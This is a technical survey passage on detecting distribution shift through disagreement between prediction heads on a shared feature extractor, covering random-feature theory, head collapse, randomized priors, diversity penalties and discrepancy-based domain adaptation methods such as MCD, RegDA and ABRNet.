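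As the random extractor gets wider, shared-sample disagreement tends to zero, because the prediction comes to depend on the training sample alone. Independent and shared-weight disagreement do not vanish, because the two heads are still trained on different samples, so a wide extractor is not an obstacle for heads with separate data.

### Disagreement-on-the-line

Lee and colleagues wanted to explain a regularity among classifiers. According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), Baek and colleagues compared many networks on source and target data in 2022 and found that, for many shifts, a network's target accuracy was a linear function of its source accuracy after rescaling both. The rate at which two networks agreed on the target was also a linear function of their agreement rate on the source, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring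 agreement needs no labels, so one can fit the line using unlabelled target data and use it to predict target accuracy.

In the regression theory, each width N gives one point, with source disagreement on one axis and target disagreement on the other. Whether the points lie on a line depends on the kind of disagreement:

- With more features than examples and no ridge penalty, independent and shared-sample disagreement lie exactly on a line. Its slope equals that of the corresponding line for prediction error.
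- With a ridge penalty, these two kinds lie only approximately on a line. Lee and colleagues bound the deviation, and the bound shrinks to zero with the penalty.
- With fewer features than examples, none of the three kinds follows a line.
- Shared-weight disagreement does not follow a line in either regime.

The last result follows from algebra. When there are more features than examples, the formula for shared-weight disagreement has two terms that change differently with N, so no single slope and intercept can fit all widths. When there are fewer features than examples, the ratio of target to source leverage changes with N.

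This is a limited negative result for the two-headed detector. Disagreement may still be higher on the target than on the source, but a measurement on networks of one width can't be reliably extrapolated to another width or, through the shared slope, to the prediction error. The theory also concerns averages over whole distributions, so even an exact line would not show which individual inputs are unfamiliar.

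Even where the relationship is linear, the line for shared-sample disagreement passes through zero, while the line for error generally does not. Unlabelled data can therefore be used to estimate the slope of the error line but not its intercept, unlike in Baek's observations. In the independent case, the gap arises because disagreement does not include the squared bias. If two predictions for an input are independent draws from the same distribution, their expected squared difference is twice their variance, so half the disagreement equals the variance part of the error.

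Lee and colleagues also tested the theory on three image datasets that violate its assumptions, using 1,000 training images and between 3,000 and 49,000 features. Shared-sample disagreement followed a line on all three, but prediction error did not follow a clear line on two of them, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a change in the relation between image and label. In one of these two datasets, the source and target tissue images came from different hospitals.

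*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* comes closer to the case of two heads on one extractor. It trained linear classifiers on frozen features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. When the classifiers differed only in their training data, each using its own random 10% of the examples, they agreed almost as often on shifted images as on source images, while their accuracy fell more. On corrupted photographs, accuracy forecasts based on these classifiers were off by 36% on average, compared with 15% when the classifiers differed instead in their random starting weights.

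This result counts against using heads that differ only by sample. In the leverage calculation, separate samples were enough to make disagreement grow with distance, but on CLIP features they barely raised disagreement. One possible explanation is that corrupted photographs have about the same leverage as clean ones in CLIP features. Another is that classifiers can differ in their scores and still choose the same class, which would hide differences that two regression heads would show.

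### What the linear and Gaussian assumptions leave out

The leverage formula requires the source features to vary in every direction. Suppose a new cabinet activates a feature that was zero in every morning reading. The labelled data don't determine its weight, and leverage is undefined. Least-squares software usually picks the smallest weights that fit, which sets this one to zero in both heads. The heads agree on the new reading, although its features lie outside the source support.

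A ridge penalty has a similar effect before the variation disappears completely. Let s be the sum of the squared feature values along some direction in a head's training sample, and let γ be the penalty. If the samples are alike, label noise contributes

2σ²·s/(s + γ)²

to the squared disagreement for a unit step in that direction. Without a penalty the last factor is 1/s, so it keeps growing as s shrinks. With γ = 10, it is 0.0001 at s = 10,000 and rises to 0.025 at s = 10, but falls back to 0.001 at s = 0.1. The heads then agree most closely along the directions that the source explored least, apart from those it explored very thoroughly.

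Gradient descent without a penalty never changes a weight whose feature is always zero in training, so two heads that start from different random weights keep their initial difference in that weight. This may be part of why starting weights mattered more than training samples in the CLIP experiment.

Two linear heads can be wrong together in the corridor, and they are also wrong together if the true function bends outside the source region, because both extrapolate along the same straight line. More data make their wrong predictions agree more closely.

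Lee and colleagues' theory assumes linear labels, which is less restrictive than it looks, but only for unstructured inputs. When n, d and N grow in proportion and all input directions have equal variance, random features can learn only the linear part of a function, and the rest acts like noise. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition*, show that this changes when one input direction has extra variance and is closely enough aligned with the direction that determines the label. The model then learns nonlinear terms too, and the linear substitute no longer predicts its error. Wi-Fi readings could well have this structure, since the robot's position is a main cause of their variation.

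The theory also replaces the real features with Gaussian ones that have the same means and covariances. The detection rates in the table depend on this step, but the leverage formula does not. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study larger models, in which n and N grow with the square of d. If the label depends on only a few directions of the input, the errors computed with Gaussian features are wrong when the training loss or the test measure is not quadratic. Average squared disagreement is quadratic, but the share of inputs above a threshold is not.

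For heads trained with squared loss, the damage may be smaller than this suggests. In a worked example, Wen and colleagues split the fitted weights into a multiple of the true weights and a remainder, and trace the non-Gaussian part of the prediction to the multiple. Two heads trained on samples of the same size should have nearly the same multiple, so most of the non-Gaussian part would cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

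A more serious problem with shared-sample disagreement is that a deep ensemble may disagree on an input for reasons that have little to do with missing data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyses random-feature regressors that share their training data but not their features, under much weaker assumptions about those features. With more features than examples and no penalty, the variance among the regressors at an input equals the expected squared gap between one of them and an infinitely wide model, so it measures how much extra width would change the prediction. This variance is proportional to the predictive variance of a Gaussian process, a standard measure of uncertainty, only if the features are Gaussian. The result does not cover heads that share an extractor and differ in their samples.

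Other recent work extends the theory of prediction error rather than of disagreement. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact formulas for the error of random-feature models under covariate shift during gradient training. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, studies a change in the relation between inputs and labels, with an application to stock returns. If the signal weakens after training, the resulting distortion of the error grows with the number of random features, whereas earlier work had found that extra features help under covariate shift.

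## Why heads on a shared extractor become alike, and what keeps them different

In the linear model above, two heads on one extractor differed because each had its own training sample. Xia and colleagues instead train both heads on the same labelled examples, so at first the heads differ only in their random starting weights. Ordinary training removes most of that difference, and the heads converge to nearly the same function. This is called head collapse, and it makes their disagreement vanish on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

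### How training removes the difference

Suppose both linear heads minimize the mean squared error on the same source examples, using the same features. If the features vary in every direction, this loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum. Both heads reach it wherever they start, so they become identical.

Gradient descent on half the mean squared error shows how quickly this happens. With learning rate η, one step changes a head's weights from w to

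w − (η/n)·Zᵀ(Zw − y).

Subtracting one head's step from the other's cancels the labels y, so the difference v = w1 − w2 changes to

v − (η/n)·ZᵀZv.

Along a principal direction of the features with variance λ, each step multiplies the difference between the heads by 1 − ηλ. If the learning rate η is small enough for stable training, the difference never grows. This also holds while the extractor is still learning, as long as both heads receive the same batches, because the labels still cancel even though Z changes at every step.

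With a learning rate of 0.1, the following share of the initial difference survives:

| Standard deviation of source features along the direction | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This helps detection, because the difference survives in the directions that the source data covers least. But engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A decay of strength δ changes the factor to 1 − η(λ + δ). With δ = 0.01, a difference in the table's bottom row shrinks as fast as one in the second row does without decay, leaving only 0.005% of it after 10,000 steps.

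In an example with two features, z1 varies across the morning readings with a standard deviation of 1, z2 is always zero, and the label is 2·z1. A new cabinet makes z2 nonzero in the afternoon, which puts those readings outside the source support. The heads start with weights (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.2, −0.4). Without weight decay, training moves both z1 weights to 2 and leaves the z2 weights unchanged. At the new reading (0, 3), the heads predict 0.9 and −1.2, so they disagree by 2.1 and the detector works. With the decay above, they disagree there by 0.0001 after 10,000 steps, and both predict almost zero.

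Training the heads on separate samples does not help with this reading, because weight decay shrinks each head's second weight to zero whatever the sample, as the ridge penalty did earlier. The heads then agree most closely where the training data provide no information.

This argument is exact only for linear heads with squared loss. A two-layer head, like those of Xia and colleagues, can reach many different minima, although heads with different weights may still make the same predictions. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) notes that reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function. For linear classifiers, if the features separate the classes perfectly and there is no weight decay, the usual classification loss has no minimum and the weights keep growing.

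### Collapse in trained networks

Almost all the experiments on collapse use classifiers. The few regression examples are small illustrations without detection scores, so the numbers below are only indirect evidence about two regression heads.

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, put 100 heads on one network and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The variance of the predicted probabilities across heads was high at first and fell to nearly zero as training went on, though not in every experiment. Similarly, in the linear calculation, longer training erases the difference between heads along weaker and weaker directions.

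Separate networks can become alike too. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined independently trained graph neural networks. Their weights differed, but they computed nearly the same function, and their predictions still agreed under covariate shift, even though their errors grew.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied ensembles in which each member is an average of M networks. If V is the variance of one network's prediction across training runs, two such averages have an expected squared difference of 2V/M, which goes to zero as M grows. In a small regression example, Kirsch fitted networks to four noisy points from a sine wave and compared ten groups of up to 64 networks each. The disagreement between groups shrank as the groups grew, even far from the data. In a test with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, detection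 of house-number pictures as outside the training distribution also worsened slowly as the groups grew.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average internally in the same way. Ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less as the networks became wider, but their accuracy stayed about the same and their AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing improved slightly. As in the linear calculation, disagreement can shrink everywhere without harm if the engineer lowers the threshold. Collapse is harmful when it shrinks disagreement more on outside inputs than on source inputs. Kirsch treats internal averaging as a hypothesis because other explanations also fit the results. All of these experiments compare whole networks, not heads on one extractor.

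### Starting weights, separate data and different architectures

Giving the heads different starting weights takes no extra computation, but how much the heads still differ after training depends on the length of training and on weight decay. In feature directions that the training data doesn't cover, the size of the difference reflects only how widely the engineer spread the starting weights.

Giving each head its own data, as some atomistic models do, creates a difference that longer training does not remove. But if the linear model is correct, only label noise makes these heads differ. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an extreme case in which an agent has received only zero rewards. Models trained on different resamples of its experience may then all learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations the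 agent has never met. Shuffling the same examples differently for each head does even less to keep the heads different, because it changes the path to the minimum but not the minimum itself.

Heads with different architectures can disagree without any randomness. Jing and Ding (2020), in *Adversarial Dual Distinct Classifiers for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argued that two heads of the same type tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. They paired an ordinary neural head with one that has no trainable weights. The second head stores the average feature vector of each class, called a prototype, and compares new inputs with it.

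On Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects from three sources, the two different heads gave an average target accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 88.8% for two neural heads. This small gain is in accuracy after adaptation, not in detection. The comparison also changes more than the architecture, because Jing and Ding update the prototypes with target images, using the model's own predictions as labels. The prototype head therefore uses information that an ordinary source-trained head lacks.

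For regression, one could pair a linear head with a nearest-neighbour head, which returns the label of the closest source example. In the corridor, where source readings end at x = 1, the linear head predicts 3 m at x = 3 and the nearest-neighbour head predicts 1 m, so they disagree by 2 m whatever their starting weights. If the label were instead the distance to the side wall, which is 1 m all along the corridor, both heads would predict 1 m everywhere and never disagree. Different architectures therefore help only if they extrapolate differently from the source labels. They may also fit the source data differently, which adds false alarms.

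Smaller differences in design can also matter. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), heads converged to similar predictions when they had the same number of trainable additions to the network and the same dropout rate (the fraction of units randomly switched off during training). Five heads with varied settings gave a better signal of epistemic uncertainty than fifteen with identical settings.

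### Fixed random functions

Osband and colleagues propose a remedy that does not depend on the labels. Each model's prediction is the sum of a trained function and a random function that stays fixed:

h_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x).

Training adjusts f_k so that the sum f_k + p_k fits the data. Near the data, f_k has to cancel the arbitrary values of p_k. Far from the data, training doesn't force this cancellation, so the random functions p_k keep the heads' predictions different.

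For linear regression this amounts to a change in weight decay. Each head adds fresh random noise of variance σ² to the labels, draws random weights θ with variance τ², and minimizes

Σ(ỹᵢ − w·zᵢ)² + γ‖w − θ‖², with γ = σ²/τ²,

where ỹᵢ are the noisy labels. The penalty pulls each head towards its own random weights instead of towards zero. Osband and colleagues prove that the resulting w is an exact random draw from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data.

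The repair is visible in the disagreement formula. Let s again be the sum of squared feature values along one direction. For a unit step in that direction, the expected squared disagreement of two such heads is

2σ²·s/(s + γ)² + 2σ²·γ/(s + γ)² = 2σ²/(s + γ).

The first term comes from the label noise, and ordinary weight decay suppresses it in unexplored directions. The second comes from the random weights and compensates for that suppression. With γ = 10, the factor multiplying 2σ² is 0.0001 at s = 10,000, 0.05 at s = 10 and 0.099 at s = 0.1. With ordinary decay, it fell back to 0.001 at s = 0.1. Disagreement now always increases as the data become sparser, and both heads can use the whole training set.

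In a direction that the source data do not cover, the expected squared disagreement is 2τ². The engineer chooses τ, so the size of the disagreement there is assumed, not measured. The proof covers only linear models, and Osband and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of networks that choose actions, not on detection with two regression heads.

### Penalties on weights and on outputs

One can also add a loss term that directly rewards differences between the heads, most simply by penalizing similar weights. In the two-feature example, the weights (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at right angles, fit every source reading and disagree by 12 at (0, 3). The penalty works here because the second feature is unexplored and the cabinet activates it. With 512 features, two heads can be at right angles because they differ along some other unexplored direction, one that the new input doesn't activate.

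Steger and colleagues tested such a penalty on ten linear classification heads attached to a frozen network, and it gave no benefit. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from photographs of places was 0.910 with the penalty and 0.911 without it. They also tried penalizing similar predictions. Doing this on the training images lowered the AUROC to between 0.42 and 0.45 on three sets of outside images, compared with about 0.90 for heads without the penalty. It raises disagreement on the inputs where a detector needs agreement. Applying the same penalty to other unlabelled images, a form of trained disagreement, raised the AUROC on pictures of textures from 0.90 to 0.94.

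Gillis and Spadon compared penalties on weights with penalties on activations, the intermediate values inside each head. They trained the heads on frozen features and repeated the experiments with ten random seeds. For the small network, they used the same source and 32 heads as before, with the pictures of house numbers as the far shift and the other half of the CIFAR-10 classes as the near shift. The detection score was the entropy of the heads' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It is zero when all heads give the same probabilities.

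Weight diversity is one minus the average absolute cosine between the heads' weight vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors are parallel and 1 when they are at right angles. The weight penalty raised it from 0.037 to 0.981, but the AUROC rose only from 0.646 to 0.656 on the near shift and fell from 0.697 to 0.685 on the far shift. The penalty helped more on ResNet-18, a stronger network, where the far-shift AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.892 and FPR95 fell from 90% to 34%.

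A weight penalty can also leave the predictions unchanged. If a head has two layers and the penalty acts on the first, the second can cancel the penalty's effect on the predictions. Gillis and Spadon found that such a penalty had no measurable effect on how differently the heads behaved on handwritten digits.

Their alternative gives each head a small layer of its own and penalizes correlations among the activations of all these layers. On the small network with ten heads, it raised the variance of predictions across heads from 0.05 to 9.3, compared with 22.1 for a deep ensemble of ten networks (all times 10⁻³). The baseline of 0.05 comes from heads that already had the weight penalty. Detection nevertheless became worse:

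| Extractor | Accuracy on source classes | Heads | Near AUROC, weight penalty | Near AUROC, activation penalty | Far AUROC, weight penalty | Far AUROC, activation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 81% | 10 | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.679 | 0.605 |
| ResNet-18 | 94% | 32 | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.892 | 0.912 |
| Wide ResNet | 95% | 32 | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.922 | 0.946 |

(The two larger networks used all ten classes as the source and other image sets as the shifts, so only comparisons within a row are fair.)

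The variance figures are weak evidence about detection because Gillis and Spadon measured them on source images, where higher variance can mean more false alarms. The deep ensemble had more than 400 times the variance of the weight-penalized heads but a slightly lower far-shift AUROC on the small network, 0.672 against 0.679.

On ResNet-18, the gain came from the penalty rather than the extra layer, since the same heads without a penalty reached a far-shift AUROC of only 0.758. Detection was best at a penalty strength of about 0.5. At a strength of 4, the far-shift AUROC fell to 0.833, even though the heads were more diverse.

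### Why the features decide whether diversity helps

Gillis and Spadon conclude that head diversity improves detection only if the extractor supplies good features. If the extractor maps different inputs to the same features, a failure known as feature collapse, no penalty on the heads can restore the difference.

A test of the idea kept the Wide ResNet architecture and changed only its training. Three versions were trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. Their accuracy on ordinary images was between 87% and 90%. With the activation penalty, the far-shift AUROC was 0.946 for the standard version and between 0.893 and 0.919 for these three. On features from a language model, the activation penalty lowered the near-shift AUROC from 0.773 to 0.752.

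The evidence for the general claim is still thin because there is no independent definition of good features, and accuracy alone is not a sufficient one. On handwritten digits, the small network was 99.8% accurate, but with ten heads the activation penalty left the near-shift AUROC unchanged and lowered the far-shift AUROC from 0.992 to 0.978. Good source accuracy therefore does not imply that making the heads more diverse will help.

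Good features also help simpler detectors. On ResNet-18, the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space gave an AUROC of 0.887 on the near shift and 0.934 on the far shift, better than any set of heads. The original classifier's highest class probability, which needs no additional heads, gave 0.859 and 0.909, about the same as the heads with the activation penalty.

### More heads on the same extractor

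The idealized calculation predicted a large benefit from extra heads, with the detection rate rising from 51% with two heads to 90% with five. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, found almost none. They used spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values, to classify satellite images by land use. They froze each network and trained several heads to classify clear images correctly and to disagree on blurred copies. The outside inputs were aerial photographs from another collection. FPR95 is again the share of outside inputs that the detector accepts:

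| Heads | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 40.5% | 38.8% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 38.3% | 39.2% |
| Standard deviation over three extractors, in points | 5.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The best and worst averages differ by 2.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation in any column. Comparing different head counts on the same extractor could reveal a smaller effect than these standard deviations suggest, but not one close to the predicted size.

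The result does not refute the calculation, because the experiment differs from it. Most importantly, the score in the table is the confidence of the averaged prediction, not the disagreement between heads. Averaging more heads makes that prediction steadier but does not measure distance along new directions. The calculation also assumed heads with independent errors, whereas Anumasa and colleagues trained theirs together on the same blurred images, so the heads may have differed in only a few ways. Finally, the calculation assumed that outside inputs lie three times as far out as source inputs, in random directions. Aerial photographs may lie much closer to satellite images than that in feature space, and the differences between the two are probably systematic.

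Gillis and Spadon did score disagreement, and the number of heads made little difference there either. On handwritten digits, going from 4 to 128 plain heads changed the near-shift AUROC from 0.924 to 0.923. With the weight penalty, the same increase in heads raised it from 0.928 to 0.939.

Adding extractors helped more in the spiking study. With five heads on each extractor, a transformer-based network had an FPR95 of 23.4% with one extractor and 14.8% with three, again using the confidence of the averaged prediction. When Anumasa and colleagues scored disagreement instead, AUROC rose from 0.947 to 0.960, but FPR95 also rose, from 21.9% to 25.8%.

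Sharing only the early layers is a compromise that takes less computation than using separate networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes heads on a common extractor as the extreme case of a TreeNet, a network that splits into separate branches at a chosen depth. Splitting earlier lets the branches learn different features but requires more parameters and more computation for each prediction.

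## Training the heads to disagree on target inputs, and the extractor to undo it

Different starting weights, random functions and weight penalties make the heads differ on some inputs, but not necessarily on the ones that need judging. An engineer who already has the unlabelled target inputs can train the heads to disagree on them. Maximum Classifier Discrepancy (Saito et al., 2018) does this, then trains the extractor to remove the disagreement. Its aim is adaptation, which means making a source-trained network accurate on the target, and finding inputs unlike the source data is only an intermediate step.

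### Three training steps

The network has one extractor and two classifier heads, each of which turns the features into probabilities for K classes. The disagreement on an input x is the average absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities:

d(x) = (1/K)·Σₖ |p₁ₖ(x) − p₂ₖ(x)|.

Let L be the heads' cross-entropy on the source examples, the usual classification loss, and let D be the average of d(x) over the target inputs. Training repeats three steps:

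- Step A: the extractor and both heads minimize L.
- Step B: the heads minimize L − D while the extractor stays fixed.
- Step C: the extractor minimizes D while the heads stay fixed.

In Step B, the source loss penalizes any difference that makes a head wrong on source examples. Where there are no source features, the heads can differ without raising this loss. The step should therefore separate them mainly on target inputs whose features lie outside the source support, called "source-dissimilar" in this section. Saito and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly when they left the source loss out of Step B. Step C then moves the target features to where the heads agree, and the source loss has kept the heads in agreement around the source features.

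An experiment with points in a plane illustrates the steps. The source was two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, and the target was the same shape rotated by 30 degrees. After ordinary source training, the two heads had nearly the same boundary between the classes. With Steps A and B, they disagreed on much of the target. With all three steps, they again made nearly the same predictions on the target, and most were correct. This is some evidence that Step B finds shifted inputs, but it comes from plots of the boundaries rather than a detection score.

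Target accuracy rose from 67.1% to 96.2% for a network trained on photographs of house numbers and adapted to handwritten digits, when Step C ran four times per batch. It rose from 52.4% to 71.9% for a network trained on computer renderings and adapted to photographs of the same 12 kinds of object.

### The bound behind the method

The justification comes from a bound on target error by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two classes, all from some set H. Write εS(h, h′) for the share of source inputs on which two classifiers disagree, εS(h) for the share that h gets wrong, and εT for the same quantities on the target. The HΔH-distance between source and target is

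2·sup |εS(h, h′) − εT(h, h′)|,

where the supremum, the smallest upper limit, runs over all pairs of classifiers in H. The distance is large if some pair agrees much more often on one distribution than on the other.

Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest combined error on source and target, and call that combined error λ = εS(h*) + εT(h*). Ignoring the uncertainty from finite samples, the bound is

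εT(h) ≤ εS(h) + ½·(HΔH-distance) + λ.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree, so εT(h) ≤ εT(h*) + εT(h, h*). By the definition of the distance, εT(h, h*) exceeds εS(h, h*) by at most half the distance. Finally, h and h* can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so εS(h, h*) ≤ εS(h) + εS(h*).

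Ben-David and colleagues do not assume covariate shift. If the relation between input and label changes so much that no classifier in H has low error on both distributions, λ is large. Measuring λ requires target labels, while measuring the distance does not.

Saito and colleagues simplify the distance by dropping εS(h, h′), which is close to zero if both classifiers are accurate on the source. This leaves the largest possible disagreement on the target. They then treat each classifier as a head on a shared extractor and train the extractor to minimize that largest disagreement. They measure disagreement by D, the average difference in the heads' probabilities, instead of by the share of inputs on which the heads choose different classes.

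Dropping the source term does little harm, since it is at most the sum of the two source errors. Restricting the search to accurate heads is also harmless when λ is small, because the proof uses only the pair h and h*, and both are then accurate on the source. More seriously, training finds one pair of heads, which may not be the pair that disagrees most. Low disagreement after Step B may mean that no accurate pair disagrees on the target, or only that the optimizer failed to find one. The simplified argument also treats λ as a small constant, but Step C can change λ because it changes the features.

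The same proof works for regression with mean absolute error because this loss satisfies the triangle inequality. Squared error does not, so it requires its own version of the distance.

### Regression heads can disagree without limit

Since class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, d(x) can never exceed 2/K, but the difference between two regression outputs has no limit. In the corridor example, the second head's slope beyond the source data depended on a constant c that had no effect on the source predictions. If the target contains readings from beyond the source data, training in Step B can keep lowering the loss by increasing c. At c = 100, the second head predicts that the robot is at 203 m for a reading of x = 3.

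A huge score at x = 3 is correct, since that reading lies outside the support. But a real network applies the same weights to source inputs, so weights that grow out of control are likely to spoil the predictions on those inputs too. Step C then has to adjust the extractor using heads whose outputs are absurd.

Even inside the source support, the target inputs pull the heads apart. Suppose that the heads are flexible enough to choose their predictions separately at every input, and let p and q be the source and target densities at x. If Step B minimizes the two squared source errors minus the absolute disagreement on the target, the contribution of x is, up to a constant for label noise,

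p·[(h1 − f)² + (h2 − f)²] − q·|h1 − h2|,

where f is the true regression function. At the minimum the heads lie at equal distances a on either side of f. The expression becomes 2pa² − 2qa, which is smallest at a = q/(2p). The disagreement is then 2a = q/p, the ratio of target density to source density.

In the earlier example, where the robot's share of time in the kitchen rises from a fifth to four fifths, q/p is 4 for kitchen readings and 0.25 elsewhere. With labels in metres, Step B would push the heads 4 m apart in the kitchen. Trained disagreement can therefore be used to detect a changed mixture of familiar inputs, which ordinary disagreement cannot. But a high score no longer implies that the input lies outside the source support, and each head is 2 m off in the kitchen. The size of this gap also depends on the unit. With labels in centimetres, the heads would be 4 cm apart, unless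 the engineer reweights the two terms.

*Enforcing Semantic Consistency for Cross Corpus Emotion Prediction using Adversarial Discrepancy Learning* (Chang, Chao and Lee, 2021) uses this loss without limiting the outputs. Its maximum regression discrepancy network rates recorded speech for activation (how energetic it is), valence (how positive) and dominance, on a scale from −3 to 3. Training follows the same three steps as the classifier method, with three extractor updates per round. One head has one layer and the other has two, to keep them from converging. The final rating is the average of their predictions.

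They measured accuracy by the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls if the predictions have the wrong mean or spread. With one collection of acted dialogues as source and another as target, adaptation raised the coefficient from 0.43 to 0.54 for activation and from 0.18 to 0.29 for valence. With source and target swapped, it rose from 0.39 to 0.53 for activation, but a domain-adversarial network reached 0.56. That method trains a discriminator to tell source features from target features and trains the extractor to make the two hard to distinguish.

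The learning rate was 10 to 50 times lower than for the network without adaptation, which may have kept the disagreement from growing out of control. Making the heads more different did not help. With ratings of podcast speech as the target, the coefficient for activation fell from 0.45 to 0.32 as the difference in depth between the heads grew from two layers to six. Using four heads instead of two lowered it from 0.47 to 0.40.

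### Bounded heatmaps for keypoints

Changing what the heads predict can also prevent runaway disagreement. In *Regressive Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Keypoint Detection*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2021) locate points such as ankles and fingertips in images. For each keypoint, their network produces a heatmap, a 64 × 64 grid of scores, and predicts the cell with the highest score. When they trained the heads to disagree on the raw scores, the scores grew everywhere on the grid, which they call a "numerical explosion".

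RegDA turns each heatmap into probabilities that add up to 1. The main head learns the task, and an adversarial head learns to match it on the source but differ from it on the target. RegDA measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

This removed the explosion, but the heads still hardly disagreed about the location, because maximizing the divergence mostly flattened the adversarial heatmap and left its peak in place. For example, suppose a grid has four cells, and the main head assigns them the probabilities 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, while the adversarial head assigns 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. The divergence is 0.71, yet both heads pick the first cell.

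When a network misplaces a right ankle, it usually puts it at another keypoint, such as the left ankle. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained the adversarial head to make this kind of mistake on target images, by placing each keypoint where the main head had located the others. They then trained the extractor to bring the two heads' predictions together. Both steps now minimize a divergence, and neither objective rewards outputs that grow without limit.

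A network trained on computer-generated hands, without adaptation, located 61.8% of the keypoints in photographs of hands to within 5% of the image size. Applying Maximum Classifier Discrepancy, a method designed for classifiers, lowered this to 54.6%. Maximizing the divergence directly gave 65.2%, and RegDA gave 72.5%. However, RegDA's wrong answers depend on an image having several keypoints, so for images with only one, Jiang and colleagues had to spread the adversarial target over the whole central area of the image. A robot's position is also a single point, so estimating it would require the same substitute.

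### The overlap score of ABRNet

Xia and colleagues also considered maximizing the difference between the heads' final outputs and rejected it, because it drives the predictions far from the truth. Their adversarial bi-regressor network, ABRNet, compares the insides of the heads as well. They pass the output of each head's first layer through a sigmoid function, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, and append the predicted coordinates. If u and v are the resulting vectors for the two heads, the soft similarity for one target input is

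S = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ (uⱼ + vⱼ − uⱼvⱼ).

The formula imitates the Jaccard similarity, which is the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. If every entry is 0 or 1, the numerator counts the entries that are 1 in both vectors and the denominator counts those that are 1 in at least one. S is then 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors that have no 1s in common.

The training loop again has three steps. First, the whole network minimizes the squared error on the source. Then the extractor is held fixed while the heads minimize that error plus S on the target, which is meant to make the heads disagree. Finally, the heads are held fixed while the extractor maximizes S.

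For entries strictly between 0 and 1, S stays in that range but no longer measures agreement alone. If all entries of both vectors equal a, then S = a/(2 − a). Two identical heads therefore score 0.82 if every entry is 0.9, but only 0.05 if every entry is 0.1. Two different heads, one with every entry at 0.9 and the other with every entry at 0.5, score 0.47, which is higher than the identical heads at 0.1. The heads can therefore lower S by making all their activations small, even if they remain identical.

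Coordinates outside the range from 0 to 1 cause a worse problem. Suppose each head has 64 hidden activations, all equal to 0.5, and both heads predict the same position in metres:

| Position predicted by both heads | Numerator | Denominator | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 16.5 | 49.5 | 0.33 |
| (5, 6) | 77 | 9 | 8.6 |
| (5, 7) | 90 | −2 | −45 |

The heads agree perfectly in every row, yet S ranges from −45 to 8.6. The denominator passes through zero between (5, 6) and (5, 7), so S is unbounded in both directions near that point. The second training step could therefore reach an arbitrarily low loss with two identical heads. On raw coordinates, the formula does not measure overlap or remove the incentive to predict extreme values.

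Xia and colleagues describe coordinates that run from 0 to the length and width of the floor, and they apply the sigmoid only to the activations. They don't mention rescaling the coordinates to between 0 and 1. If their program does rescale them, S behaves well as long as the predictions also stay in that range. Anyone reusing the formula should rescale the coordinates or leave them out.

### Mixed inputs and the measured gains

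Xia and colleagues write that this training leaves the two regressors very similar, which makes their method ineffective against a considerable shift. They therefore added a mechanism that mixes pairs of source and target inputs and does not use disagreement. One mixture is 70% source and 30% target, and the other is 30% source and 70% target. If a source signal is −50 and a target signal is −70, the mixtures are −56 and −64, which reduces the gap from 20 to 8. A discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of mixture apart by their features and predicted positions, and the extractor learns to make them harder to distinguish.

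The average errors after adaptation were as follows:

| Method | Localization, two types of sensor | Localization, three or four types | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.40 | 0.94 | 0.498 |
| Domain-adversarial network | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.315 |
| Maximum Classifier Discrepancy | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.450 |
| ABRNet | 1.04 | 0.67 | 0.217 |

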